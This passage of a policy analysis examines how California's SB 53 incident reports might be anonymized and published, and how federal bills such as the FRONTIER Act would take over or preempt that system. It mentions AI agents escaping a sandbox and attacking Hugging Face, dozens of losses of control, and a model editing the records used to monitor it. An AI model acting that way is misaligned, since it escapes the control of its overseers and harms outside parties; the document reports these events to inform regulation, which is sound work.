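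Even if OES publishes only the number of incidents, that can be enough to identify a company. Readers who remember Alder's accident will realize that there was another incident. It could have happened at any of the six companies, since Alder might have had both, but Alder knows that it happened at one of its five rivals. Reporters would then call every company. Birch could not safely deny the incident, because a false denial might break SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the other five companies deny that it was theirs and Birch declines to comment, readers will have a good idea where it happened.

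If OES adds the category, readers learn that one incident was a loss of control and the other a model deceiving its developer. The second fact is probably the most valuable one OES could publish, because legislators would learn that a model had deceived its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. Readers could also use it to try to identify the developer by searching companies' published model reports for signs of deceptive behavior, although several companies might have described something similar.

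The month adds much less for legislators but could easily expose Birch. Readers could compare it with product launches, service interruptions and changes to safety frameworks. If Birch were the only company to postpone a launch in September, it would be the obvious suspect. The month reveals nothing about Alder that newspapers had not already reported.

| What OES publishes | What readers learn about the second incident | Chance of identifying Birch |
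|---|---|---|
| Count, categories and months | A model deceived its developer in September | High, if Birch did something unusual that month |
| Count and categories | A model deceived its developer at some point | Moderate |
| Count only | It happened | Lower, but reporters can question every company |
| "Fewer than ten" | Nothing, since the total could be one or zero | Very low |

OES should therefore omit the month before it omits the category. It could also report category totals covering several years, but if it updated them annually, readers could subtract the old totals from the new ones to recover the latest year's figures.

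A general lesson might be more useful than any of these figures. SB 53 calls for "information" about incidents, which doesn't have to be numerical. In the example, OES could warn that a model had been able to edit the records used to monitor it, without saying when or where. Other developers could then check their own systems. OES would have to wait if the warning would help attackers exploit a weakness that Birch had not yet fixed.

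### Whistleblowers are easier to identify

Anonymizing reports is harder for the Attorney General, because the person at risk of being identified is an employee. A company's safety team may be small, so if the Attorney General reported one complaint in May about risk assessments, managers might identify the employee just by remembering who had objected to an assessment that spring. Under the rule protecting employees' confidentiality, the Attorney General may therefore be able to publish little more than the total number of complaints.

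That total may also be low because the annual report has to cover only disclosures from covered employees, so the Attorney General could leave out complaints from other staff. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection.

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* raises another doubt, about whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It almost certainly means California's, because SB 53 lists federal authorities separately and requires the Attorney General to report on the disclosures to California's Legislature. But if confused employees complain only to federal officials, the state's total will not include their complaints.

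### What would a zero mean?

It is quite possible that the first OES report will list no incidents. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, notes the state's position that the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. In November, the Governor of California referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. OES could report no incidents a few weeks later without contradicting him, because most of those events may not have met the law's definition.

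A count of zero incidents could mean that nothing serious happened, that serious events happened but nobody was hurt, or that developers failed to report incidents that qualified. The first might justify leaving the law alone, the second might justify broadening the definition of a reportable incident, and the third would call for enforcement.

An incident might also be missing because OES has received a report but not yet reviewed it, or because a developer told only the police about an emergency. OES might leave out an incident because disclosing its existence would endanger national security. In that case, it should avoid printing a zero, which would be false, and say that it withheld information if it can do so safely.

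OES could make a zero easier to interpret by publishing some additional figures.

| Additional figure | What it would help show | Does SB 53 permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions from the public | Whether outsiders noticed incidents that developers did not report | Yes, if OES reviewed them and they describe critical safety incidents; probably for the rest |
| Reports that OES judged not to qualify | Whether worrying events fell below the threshold | Probably |
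| Late reports | Whether developers were slow to come forward | Probably, but OES would need to know when they discovered the incidents |
| Referrals to the Attorney General | Whether OES suspected violations | Probably, unless a figure would compromise something the law protects |

SB 53 specifies what the annual report must contain and what it must leave out, but does not expressly bar OES from including other material. OES could take a stricter view and exclude figures on reports of events that do not qualify as critical safety incidents, since those reports are not "information about critical safety incidents". But agencies ordinarily publish figures about their own work, and the Legislature told courts to interpret the act liberally. OES could avoid the question by publishing the figures separately.

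The number of reports that did not qualify as critical safety incidents would be especially useful. If OES announced four such reports and no critical safety incidents, legislators would learn that developers were using the system and that some events developers thought worth reporting fell below the threshold. If OES had received no reports, legislators would have more reason to ask whether developers were looking for incidents.

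Late reports are harder to count because OES may not know when companies discovered the incidents. OES could publish the average time between an incident and its report, but a long delay might only mean that the company took months to notice the incident. A count of referrals could miss some investigations, since the Attorney General can investigate without a referral.

OES could also report how many companies had sent internal-use summaries. California keeps no list of covered developers, so the count would roughly show how many companies were taking part. It would not reveal the summaries' contents, but OES might still hesitate to publish it because the law restricts access to the summaries.

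None of these figures would include an incident that a developer hid and nobody else noticed. An investigation may find much more, as the Attorney General's did when OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control. But SB 53 may not have covered any of them, so even a complete OES total could have been zero.

### Should the companies stay anonymous?

The Legislature's reason for secrecy is security, as it is for the public records exemption. Naming a company with an unfixed weakness could show attackers where to look. The Governor of California (2025) likewise described the California Report on Frontier AI Policy as recommending how to balance transparency against concerns such as security risks.

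That argument is less persuasive once the company has fixed the weakness. Trade secrets are also a fairly weak reason for withholding a developer's name, because the name alone usually would not reveal how the developer trains or monitors its models, though a description of the incident might. SB 53 already requires OES to leave out trade secrets and dangerous details, so anonymity mostly adds protection for the company's reputation.

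A better reason for protecting reputations is to encourage candor, as aviation has long tried to do. NASA collects confidential safety reports from American pilots and removes identifying details before sharing them, on the theory that people report more mistakes when they don't fear exposure. The comparison is imperfect because NASA's system is voluntary and SB 53's is mostly mandatory, but anonymity may still encourage developers to report borderline events and incidents involving their less powerful models.

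The case for naming companies rests on public pressure. The California Report favored "public-facing transparency requirements to best advance accountability", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). That recommendation concerns developers' disclosures about their risks and precautions, and does not necessarily support having the state name companies after incidents. But the same reasoning applies, because customers, investors and employees cannot press a company to improve if they do not know that it had an incident.

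The Legislature found in SB 53 that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". Anonymous totals do little for competition, because customers cannot use them to choose a safer developer. They may also be unfair to companies with good records, which come under suspicion when OES reports an incident without naming the developer involved.

How much company names matter depends on the purpose of the reports. Ziosi and colleagues treat SB 53 mainly as a source of evidence for future policy, and legislators can learn from an incident's category and cause without knowing the company involved. The name matters much more if the purpose is to make a particular company behave better.

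The state can still name companies outside the annual reports. Attorney General Rob Bonta named OpenAI in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release announcing the lawsuit against the company. But a lawsuit requires an alleged violation, and a company can have a serious incident without breaking the law. For those cases, the Legislature could have OES name the company after a fixed delay, perhaps a year, unless the weakness involved was still dangerous. OES could not do this in its annual report under current law, which requires the report to be anonymized.

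## Which federal bodies would take over, and with what powers?

The most detailed federal proposals of 2026 would put the Department of Commerce in charge of frontier AI. In the first two, Commerce would receive incident reports, as the Office of Emergency Services (OES) does in California. It would also write binding rules and license auditors, which OES cannot do. Attorneys general would still bring the lawsuits, but state attorneys general would share that power with the U.S. Attorney General.

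Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a long discussion draft in June and introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Trahan announced a revised version in November.

### What CAISI does now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, tests AI models and develops guidance with companies' cooperation. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Under that name, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no power to make a company hand over a model, report an incident or delay a release. An executive order in June 2026 continued the voluntary approach. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that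 the order also calls for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that companies can choose to join. The order gives other tasks to CISA, the cybersecurity agency in the Department of Homeland Security.

The Commerce Department set up CAISI, so a future secretary could reorganize or close it. The June discussion draft would establish it by statute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a House Science Committee text from the same month, would also create an AI center by statute.

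### The June discussion draft

U.S. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) on June 4 as a discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The 269-page draft also covers workforce training, fraud and research. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

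CAISI would be the main administrator. It would receive incident reports, evaluate AI systems and license auditors, according to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Its guidelines and standards for AI security would remain voluntary, while Commerce would make the binding rules. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. It would also let CAISI charge fees to auditors and large developers and pay technical experts above the normal federal salary scale. For comparison, the Governor of California's budget proposal included $618,000 a year for OES's work under SB 53.

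The draft resembles SB 53. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, and every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The sponsors' summary does not define a critical safety incident.

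Commentators disagree about who would receive the 24-hour reports. The summary describes both deadlines in one sentence and names only CAISI as the recipient. The natural reading is that CAISI would receive the 24-hour reports too, but the sentence may have merged two separate duties. Under SB 53, emergency disclosures go to an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, and under the bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced seven weeks later, they go to law enforcement. The sponsors may have changed the recipient between the two versions, or the summary may have simplified the original rule. The recipient matters because CAISI has technical experts but no police powers.

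CAISI would license independent verification organizations. Every large developer would have to hire one to check whether the developer followed its own framework and whether the framework was good enough. The organization would send its findings to CAISI and could refer violations to the US Attorney General.

Fines could reach $1 million a day. Federal and state attorneys general could ask courts for injunctions, and state attorneys general could also choose to receive incident reports, audit reports and auditors' referrals. The draft would protect whistleblowers, including independent contractors. A company that retaliated would have to reinstate the worker and pay double the lost wages, with interest.

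### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists four other sponsors, two from each party.

The new bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give most of the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint without a Senate vote. The bill does not mention CAISI.

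| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July |
|---|---|---|
| Receives incident reports | CAISI | Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency deadline | 24 hours; recipient disputed | 24 hours, to law enforcement |
| Makes rules | Commerce | Under Secretary |
| Audits developers | Licensed auditors, for large developers | Independent auditors for large developers; licensed ones as well for very large developers |
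| Maximum ordinary penalty | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day |
| State attorneys general | May opt to receive reports; may seek injunctions | May opt to receive reports; may then sue for penalties and injunctions |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Funding for the administrator | $100 million a year authorized, 2027–2029 | No general funding authorized |

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions. The rest of the bill gives that official a long list of duties. The criticism is fair, because the bill authorizes no general budget and none of the special hiring powers that CAISI would have had under the June draft. The only fees in the bill would cover the cost of registering large developers. Congress could fund the office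 through the annual spending bills, but the Under Secretary would have only 180 days from enactment to write three sets of regulations and open the reporting system.

#### Which companies the bill covers

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model by the same computing threshold as SB 53, but it sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. The totals include affiliates, cover the previous 36 months, and are recalculated each month.

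| | Revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The FRONTIER Act's spending test would cover a start-up with wealthy investors and few customers. A company that earned $300 million in its best year could avoid SB 53's heavier duties, but it would count as a large developer under the federal bill if it had spent $1 billion on AI over three years. Conversely, a company with high revenue that trained one frontier model cheaply would be a large developer under SB 53 but might not be one under the federal bill.

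Large developers would have to register with the Under Secretary, pay a fee, name their main owners and provide three contacts. The Under Secretary would publish a list of registered companies. An unregistered large developer could not lawfully develop or operate a frontier model, and would face a penalty of $10,000 a day.

#### What counts as an incident

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident has the same four categories as SB 53's but drops the injury requirement from two of them.

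| Category | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft or alteration | Only if death or bodily injury results | Always |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if death or bodily injury results | Always |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes | Yes | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke deception | The same |

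OpenAI would probably have had to report the July intrusion under this definition. Its agents left their sandbox and attacked another company, which seems clearly to be a loss of control. The definition would not have required that anyone be hurt or that the agents deceive OpenAI.

The reporting period would also have started sooner. It begins when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company could not wait until it had finished investigating. OpenAI's staff noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. If that was enough to establish a reasonable belief that the company had lost control of a frontier model, the first report would have been due around May 29, about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

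The FRONTIER Act does not define loss of control. A developer could argue that an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website was still under control because staff could switch it off. OpenAI's witness made a similar point to California legislators in August. The definition makes little difference under SB 53 when nobody is hurt, but under the FRONTIER Act it could determine whether a company has to report and how many reports Commerce receives. OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control in testing, and the bill might require a separate report on each one that involved a frontier model.

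#### What happens to a report

Incident reports would at first contain much the same information as California's, but the Under Secretary could require more by regulation, such as the model's name and the cause of the incident. The public could also submit reports.

Every three months, large developers would send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from in-house models. They could use another schedule only if the Under Secretary agreed, whereas in California a developer only has to inform OES. The Under Secretary would have to review these summaries and developers' incident reports.

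The emergency rule has much the same ambiguity as SB 53's. A developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The 72-hour duty to report to the Under Secretary applies "except as provided in" that emergency rule. A developer could argue that telling law enforcement replaces the report to the Under Secretary, and "except as provided in" supports that argument more strongly than "subject to" does in SB 53. A sentence requiring both reports would remove the ambiguity.

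The Under Secretary would have to limit access to the reports to staff who need to see them. But the bill's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public records law, covers only material from the licensed auditors' assessments, not incident reports. Commerce could probably withhold many incident reports under existing exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information, but it would have to justify doing so.

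From January 1, 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the President an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about reviewed incidents. California's law has similar wording. The federal totals would be more informative if the wider definition produced dozens of reports a year, because data about many incidents is easier to anonymize.

#### Who makes the rules

The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, review them every year, and decide when a change to a model or framework is big enough to trigger a new disclosure. A federal minimum would limit the freedom companies have under SB 53, although the bill lets the Under Secretary decide how demanding to make it.

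The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority "narrow." The bill lists the subjects on which the Under Secretary can make rules, and the definition of a critical safety incident is not among them. Commerce could change the reporting form, but it might not be able to issue a binding definition of loss of control.

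The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. That makes sense if the main worry is that cheaper computing will bring harmless models and small companies under the law, but better training methods could also make a model dangerous with less computing power. The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider gains in efficiency, but covering a less powerful model, like one of those in Anthropic's incidents, would take an act of Congress.

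#### Two kinds of audit

The bill would require a compliance audit to establish whether a large developer had followed its own framework. It would also require an audit by an independent verification organization to assess whether a very large developer's framework and precautions were adequate.

A large developer would hire an outside firm to audit its compliance every year. The auditor would need expertise in frontier AI safety but no federal license. Neither company could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to give the auditor access to the records, staff and systems it needed, then publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Copies would go to the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who had opted in.

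Very large developers would face the second assessment as well. The verification organization would report at least every six months, and each report would start a series of deadlines:

- After 14 days, the developer must tell the organization how it will respond to any recommended corrections.
- Within another seven days, the organization must give its opinion on whether that response is adequate.
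- By day 30, the developer must send Commerce a summary of the findings, including the opinion, and publish the assessment with redactions.

If new information undermined an earlier favorable finding, the organization would have seven days to submit a supplemental report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident. OES has no comparable way to check whether a developer's account is complete.

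The organization would judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose an auditor expected a model to produce $200 billion in benefits and estimated a 1% chance that it would cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss would be $10 billion, so the model could pass a simple version of the test. The estimates of benefit and loss would be very uncertain, and the people who gained might not be the people at risk. The Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for assessments but would have to work within this definition.

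Commerce would have to revoke an auditor's license if models the auditor had verified failed to meet the standard, unless the auditor had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives auditors a reason to report weaknesses. But the bill also protects them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. The exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The main pressure on a careless auditor would therefore come from Commerce. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report each year on whether there were enough auditors and whether they were independent of the industry.

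#### Lawsuits, penalties and the states

The Under Secretary could not sue developers or fine them. The US Attorney General would bring cases, so different offices would handle incident reports and lawsuits, as in California. The bill sends audit reports to the US Attorney General but does not expressly do the same for incident reports. Commerce could presumably share incident reports with government lawyers who needed them, but unless it set up a regular way to refer cases, the US Attorney General could face some of the same difficulty as California's.

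State attorneys general who opted in would be entitled to the incident reports and in-house risk summaries that developers send to Commerce, but would not automatically receive 24-hour reports sent to law enforcement. A state that had opted in could sue for penalties and injunctions, but would normally have to notify the US Attorney General and the Under Secretary first. The US Attorney General could join the case. If the federal government sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait and could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits.

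The bill says that states may opt in "pursuant to the regulations," but it permits but does not require the Under Secretary to write those regulations. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, a state might have to persuade a court that it could have the reports anyway. Its power to sue would also be in doubt, because only an attorney general who has opted in can bring a case.

The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, as in California. The bill would count each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, while SB 53 leaves open whether to do so. The federal penalty would apply to every frontier developer, so even a small company could owe it for hiding an incident.

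The FRONTIER Act is weaker than SB 53 on false statements by developers. Its penalties cover only false statements in the report on a new model, a large developer's registration, and the report that a very large developer sends to Commerce after an assessment. California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk made elsewhere, such as in an interview or a blog post. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, notes that the federal bill also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. Employees could still contact federal officials, but the bill itself would not protect them from losing their jobs.

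#### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or in-house use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could act without that official's agreement.

An order would begin as a provisional one. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too close. If the Secretary served an order on March 1, it would take effect that day and work as follows:

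| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 11 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| April 10 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer applied on March 11 |
| April 15 | Provisional order expires after 45 days, unless a final order has replaced it |
| July 13 | A final order issued on April 14 expires after 90 days |

The Secretary could renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal would require a new finding of imminent risk. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

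Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. After that, only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could hear a challenge, and the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. These limits would stop a developer from delaying an urgent shutdown through litigation, but they also mean that a mistaken order could keep a product off the market for more than a month before a judge could consider whether the evidence justified it.

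Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not escape a suspension by slightly changing and renaming the model.

The Secretary might have struggled to justify such an order in July. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk by the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53, and the break-in at Hugging Face was far below them. The Secretary could have argued that hundreds of agents still attacking outside systems might soon do much worse. But the break-in had been over for a week when OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20, which would have weakened the case that the danger was imminent.

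If a verification organization found that a developer's monitoring was poor but did not think a catastrophe was imminent, the bill would not expressly let Commerce order the developer to fix it. The developer would have to answer the finding and publish a redacted version of it. Commerce could order another assessment, and a court could intervene if the developer had broken its own framework or the federal minimum. The bill does require regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase appears among the rules for auditors and may apply only to them.

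### Trahan's November revision

Trahan's November 19 revision appears to address that gap. It adds corrective orders, which, judging by their name, would let the government require a developer to fix a problem without waiting for an emergency. It would also create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official. That would give the administrator a firmer legal basis than a line in the definitions, although the job could stay empty while the Senate considered a nominee.

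The revision also widens the definition of a critical safety incident. The July bill had kept California's narrow deception category, and its definition still excluded many near misses.

On November 19 Trahan released only a section-by-section summary and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The full text usually contains the most important details of a power like corrective orders: how much evidence the government needs, how quickly a company must comply, and whether it can appeal before complying. The wording will also determine whether the new office takes over all of the Under Secretary's work and whether states keep the same rights to receive reports and sue. Until the text is released, the July bill remains the best guide to how a Commerce administrator would operate.

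### Other proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the leading role to the Department of Homeland Security instead of Commerce. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky AI models. Its sponsors unveiled it on July 23, the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced. Homeland Security is the closest federal counterpart to OES, since both deal with disasters and cyberattacks.

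Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the Secure AI Development Act on July 21. It would set up a framework for testing frontier models before companies deploy them, according to an Axios report cited in Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Reuters reported on a separate Senate draft in September. The SAFE AI Act is still an outline, so it is too early to compare its administrator with the Under Secretary or CAISI in the same detail.

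### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate by mid-September.

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft; its sponsors introduced the frontier AI part separately |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 23; sent to House committees |
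| Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act | Summary released November 19, with the text to follow |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unveiled July 23; not law |
| Secure AI Development Act | Introduced July 21; not law |
| Senate draft reported by Reuters | Draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline |

The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. Unless Congress acts within weeks, supporters will have to reintroduce their bills, and Trahan could start from her November revision.

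## What would become of California's system if a federal one arrived?

Federal rules could displace California's in two main ways. The Office of Emergency Services (OES) could choose to accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own, which would affect only incident reports. Or Congress could bar states from enforcing laws like SB 53, which could end the Attorney General's power to seek SB 53 penalties and most of OES's work under the law. OES would probably lose more than the Attorney General, who could still sue under older California laws and could gain access to federal incident reports.

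### When OES accepts a federal rule

SB 53 lets OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow instead of California's reporting rules. The document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It does not have to require reports to California.

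A designation affects a company only after the company tells OES that it intends to use the federal rule. SB 53 then treats the company as complying with California's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard, until the company withdraws its declaration or OES revokes the designation. OES must revoke the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions, for example if a federal agency extends a 72-hour deadline to 60 days. Until OES revokes it, companies could keep using the weaker rule.

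Even voluntary federal guidance can qualify for designation by OES. Suppose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked developers, in a published guideline, to report incidents within ten days, and OES designated that guideline. A company that told OES it would follow the guideline and then didn't would violate SB 53, though it would break no federal law.

OES would have to judge whether a federal rule is close enough to California's. The June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would be a difficult case. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft's definition of a critical safety incident does not require actual harm, but it leaves out models that deceive their developers. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would qualify more easily because it covers all four of California's incident categories, defines two of them more broadly, and sets a shorter deadline.

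OES probably has not designated anything yet, because Congress has passed none of the federal bills and CAISI cannot require incident reports.

### What a designation would leave in place

The designation clause applies only to section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, which contains the 15-day and 24-hour reporting duties. A designation would not change the safety framework requirement, the reports on new models, the internal-use summaries or the ban on false statements, which are in section 22757.12, or the whistleblower protections, which are in the Labor Code.

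OES could therefore receive a summary in April warning that an in-house model might escape its controls, but never see the report when the model escaped in June. Its annual incident figures would also become less complete, because they cover only incidents that OES has reviewed. If half the large developers switched to a federal rule, the California total might fall even if incidents became more common. OES could reduce the confusion by publishing the number of companies that had switched.

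### A missed federal deadline

In this invented example, OES has designated a federal rule with a 72-hour deadline, and a large frontier developer has declared that it will follow the rule. The company then loses control of a model, and somebody is injured.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 4, 9 a.m. | The company discovers the incident |
| May 7, 9 a.m. | The federal deadline passes |
| May 12 | The company reports to the federal agency |
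| May 19 | California's ordinary 15-day deadline |

If the company had stayed with California's rule, it could have reported to OES on May 12 and been on time. Because it chose the federal rule, it was five days late, and SB 53 makes that failure "a violation of this chapter".

It is less certain that the company would owe a penalty, because the penalty section does not cover every violation of the chapter. It does cover a large developer that "fails to report an incident as required by Section 22757.13". The company could argue that it did report the incident, and that the deadline it missed was in a federal rule rather than in that section. I think the state has the stronger argument, because Section 22757.13 allowed the company to use the federal rule and makes missing the deadline a violation.

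The state could also point out that SB 53 treats the company as complying only to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If the company loses that protection because its report was late, it still owes OES an ordinary report by May 19. A cautious company would send OES a copy before then, although this would not undo the missed federal deadline. Withdrawing its declaration on May 8 probably would not help either, since nothing in SB 53 suggests that a withdrawal applies to past conduct. A smaller frontier developer would commit the same violation but owe no penalty.

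California might never learn about the late report. OES would have the company's declaration on file, but the company would send the report only to the federal agency, and SB 53 cannot make that agency share it. The state would have to hear about it from a victim, the press, an employee or the agency acting voluntarily. A covered employee who told California's Attorney General about the missed deadline would have whistleblower protection, because the company would have violated SB 53.

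OES could prevent much of this problem before designating a rule. It does not have to designate any rule, so it could wait until the federal agency agreed to send California copies of the reports, or at least to identify late ones. It should also designate only the reporting provisions of a broad federal law, because the clause on violations refers to the designated law's requirements without limiting them to reporting. If OES designated the whole FRONTIER Act, a company that hired its auditor late might also violate SB 53.

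### Federal definitions and contracts

When the Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it must also align them with federal ones where that is consistent with the law's purposes. If Congress adopted the FRONTIER Act's spending test without preempting California's law, the department would have to consider recommending a similar test.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. For example, a contract for secret military work might forbid a company from telling anyone outside the federal government about an incident. The company could then have a good reason not to report it to OES, but it would still have to comply with the rest of SB 53.

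### The June draft's three-year bar

The June draft would bar states for three years from establishing, keeping in effect or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Because the bar covers keeping laws in effect, SB 53 would not be safe just because California passed it first. The draft exempts generally applicable laws, powers it gives states, and laws about what happens after deployment.

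The preemption in the draft Great American AI Act is much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. But the Future of Privacy Forum expects the draft to affect laws like SB 53 most. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could preempt the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

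Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI explains in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft defines development as a developer's acts before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. SB 53's safety framework deals directly with those decisions. The internal-use summaries would probably be preempted too, because a company that uses a model only in-house has not deployed it.

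California's best argument concerns incidents involving models already on the market, because a report about an accident with a released model does not obviously regulate anything the developer did before deployment. If a court agreed, OES could keep receiving those reports but lose the ones about models still in testing, such as those behind the July intrusion.

Bullock expects courts to consider what a state law does in practice as well as how legislators describe it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on certain meat sales because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred the state from doing. California therefore probably could not save its framework requirement by calling it a condition for selling AI models in the state.

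The bar would suspend SB 53's duties rather than repeal them, so they should return after three years unless Congress extended the bar. OES would then have to restart a reporting system it might not have used since 2027. While the bar lasted, California could not adopt many of the stronger rules Governor Newsom recommended in November 2026. Bullock thinks the loss of such future laws matters more than the loss of existing ones.

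### Would SB 53 survive the FRONTIER Act?

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would preempt state laws only on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, but the preemption would not expire. Under section 9, states could not "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. The bill does not define "new", and whether SB 53 survives could depend on how that word is interpreted.

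| Possible meaning of "new" | Effect on SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Imposed after the FRONTIER Act becomes law | SB 53 survives, but California cannot add to it in these areas |
| Beyond what the FRONTIER Act requires | Some matching duties may survive; a separate report to OES may not |
| Created specially for AI developers, in addition to general law | SB 53's disclosure and reporting duties end |

The first meaning is the most natural, since companies have had these obligations since January 2026. California could also point out that the same sponsors' June draft expressly covered state laws already in effect, while the July bill does not use those words. A developer would reply that the ban on enforcing state laws must apply to existing ones. But a ban on enforcement would still have a purpose if it covered only later laws, because it would stop a state from applying a law passed in defiance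 of the ban.

The sponsors clearly meant to displace SB 53. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* repeats the phrase "new substantive obligations" but gives SB 53 as an example of the laws the clause targets. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* also treats California's law as one the bill would override. But the summary is not part of the bill, and judges disagree about how much weight to give such documents. California would have a serious argument that SB 53 survives, but it could easily lose. Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting "new" or stating which existing laws it means to override.

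If SB 53 survived, a developer might have to report the same incident to Commerce within 72 hours and to OES within 15 days. OES could then designate the federal rule and spare companies the second report.

If SB 53 did not survive, there could be a gap before the federal system was ready. Section 9 has no delayed starting date, but other parts of the bill do. Suppose the bill became law on March 1, 2027:

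| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
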